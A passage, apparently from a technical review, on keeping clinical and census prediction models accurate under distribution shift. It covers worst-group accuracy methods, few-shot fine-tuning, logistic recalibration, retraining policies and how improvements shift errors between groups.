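The same method can lower worst-group accuracy where it is already relatively high. In predicting income from census data, DR-TFM raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts.

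Results on medical images are also mixed. Li and colleagues tested five training methods with and without the groups that CAPRA predicts from the images. Without CAPRA, DFR had the best worst-group accuracy of the five on chest X-rays (77.7%) but one of the lowest on skin lesions (26.8%). Adding CAPRA's groups raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. The exception was DFR on chest X-rays, where it fell by 3.2 points and balanced accuracy, the average over classes, fell by 8.5. The largest gains were for group DRO on skin lesions and retinal photographs, but its results without CAPRA were unusually poor.

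All these methods assume that the data within each group stay the same and only the proportions of the groups change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the kinds of images within CelebA's minority group, and one leading method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7%.

### A few labelled cases from the new site

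Reweighting old data can't teach a model a relation that the old data don't contain. Helli and colleagues reviewed four benchmarks of shifts between places or over time, and specialised robust methods didn't consistently beat ordinary ones in any of them.

Zeng and colleagues instead used 32 labelled cases from the new state. They wrote each census record out as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Then they fine-tuned the network on the 32 cases. On the health insurance task, the fine-tuned network scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost in the 500 moves between states with the most outcome shift. Before fine-tuning, the language model's numbers gave no advantage on that task.

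The method needs 64 labelled cases in total, 32 for fine-tuning and another 32 for choosing the settings. Using all 64 to choose settings, with no fine-tuning, was clearly worse on two of the three tasks. Even 64 cases are too few to confirm that the repair worked, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 64 cases has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Recalibration and retraining

Local recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities. A common form fits two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

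$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose a model is trained at a hospital where 20% of patients have a disease and then used at one where 2% do, and the disease looks the same in both. The odds of disease fall from 0.25 to 0.0204, so every patient's predicted odds should be multiplied by 0.082. That means b = 1 and a = −2.5, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes 7.5%.

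Recalibration suits models that still rank patients well, like those for kidney injury in veterans' hospitals. It needs few labels. About 100 observed events are enough to estimate the ratio of actual to predicted events with a standard error of roughly 10%. But recalibration with a positive slope b doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

Recalibrating on everyone can also harm one group while helping another. Suppose two groups of equal size both have predicted risks of 10%, but their true risks are 10% and 30%. Recalibrating on everyone changes all the predictions to 20%. The average is now right and the second group's predictions are closer to its true risk, but the first group's predictions, which were correct, are now twice its true risk. Recalibrating each group separately avoids this if the hospital records which group each patient belongs to and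 has enough outcomes from each group.

Retraining can also change the ranking. A hospital can retrain on a schedule or when an alarm goes off. Scheduled retraining will eventually include data from slow drift that set off no alarm, while alarm-triggered retraining responds faster to a sudden change. The two policies work well together, because the schedule limits the damage from changes the monitor can't detect.

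Retraining a model too soon after a change can increase its error. If a risk rises from 20% to 25%, a model trained on plenty of old data is wrong by 5 points. An estimate from 20 new cases alone has a standard error of about 10 points, so the old model will usually be closer. Combining old and new data reduces the noise but keeps some of the old model's error.

Another option is to train a model to handle drift. Helli and colleagues pretrained Drift-Resilient TabPFN on synthetic datasets in which causal relations change over time. Given dated training cases, it estimates how the relations in the data are changing and extrapolates to later periods. Across 18 datasets, its accuracy on later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Eight of those datasets were synthetic, which may favour a model pretrained on synthetic drift. Extrapolation is also unlikely to predict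 an abrupt change, such as a new coding system.

### Who pays for the improvement

Methods that minimize the worst group's error can do so by increasing the error in other groups. In the two-threshold example, group DRO would set the threshold at 0.5, which among 1,000 people would prevent about 6 errors in the small group and add about 119 in the large one.

On real data the trade-off is often much better. Sagawa and colleagues defend group DRO by pointing out that it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points while lowering average accuracy only slightly. The comparison of averages also holds only if the mix of groups stays the same. On Waterbirds, group DRO lost 3.5 points on average but gained at least 27.7 in the group where standard training did worst. If additional cases from that group made up 11% of the total, with the rest mixed as before, group DRO would match or beat standard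 training on average.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the label where that share is lowest. A model can detect more disease in a neglected group by flagging more patients, many of whom don't have the disease. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from a missed case and from an unnecessary test, and neither measure accounts for those harms.

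Routine updates can also shift errors between groups. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% for 95% of patients and lowers it from 80% to 70% for the other 5%. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.9%, so a hospital that checks only the average would approve the update. If the hospital checks each group separately and records which group each patient belongs to, it can use the new model for the larger group and keep the old one for the smaller group.
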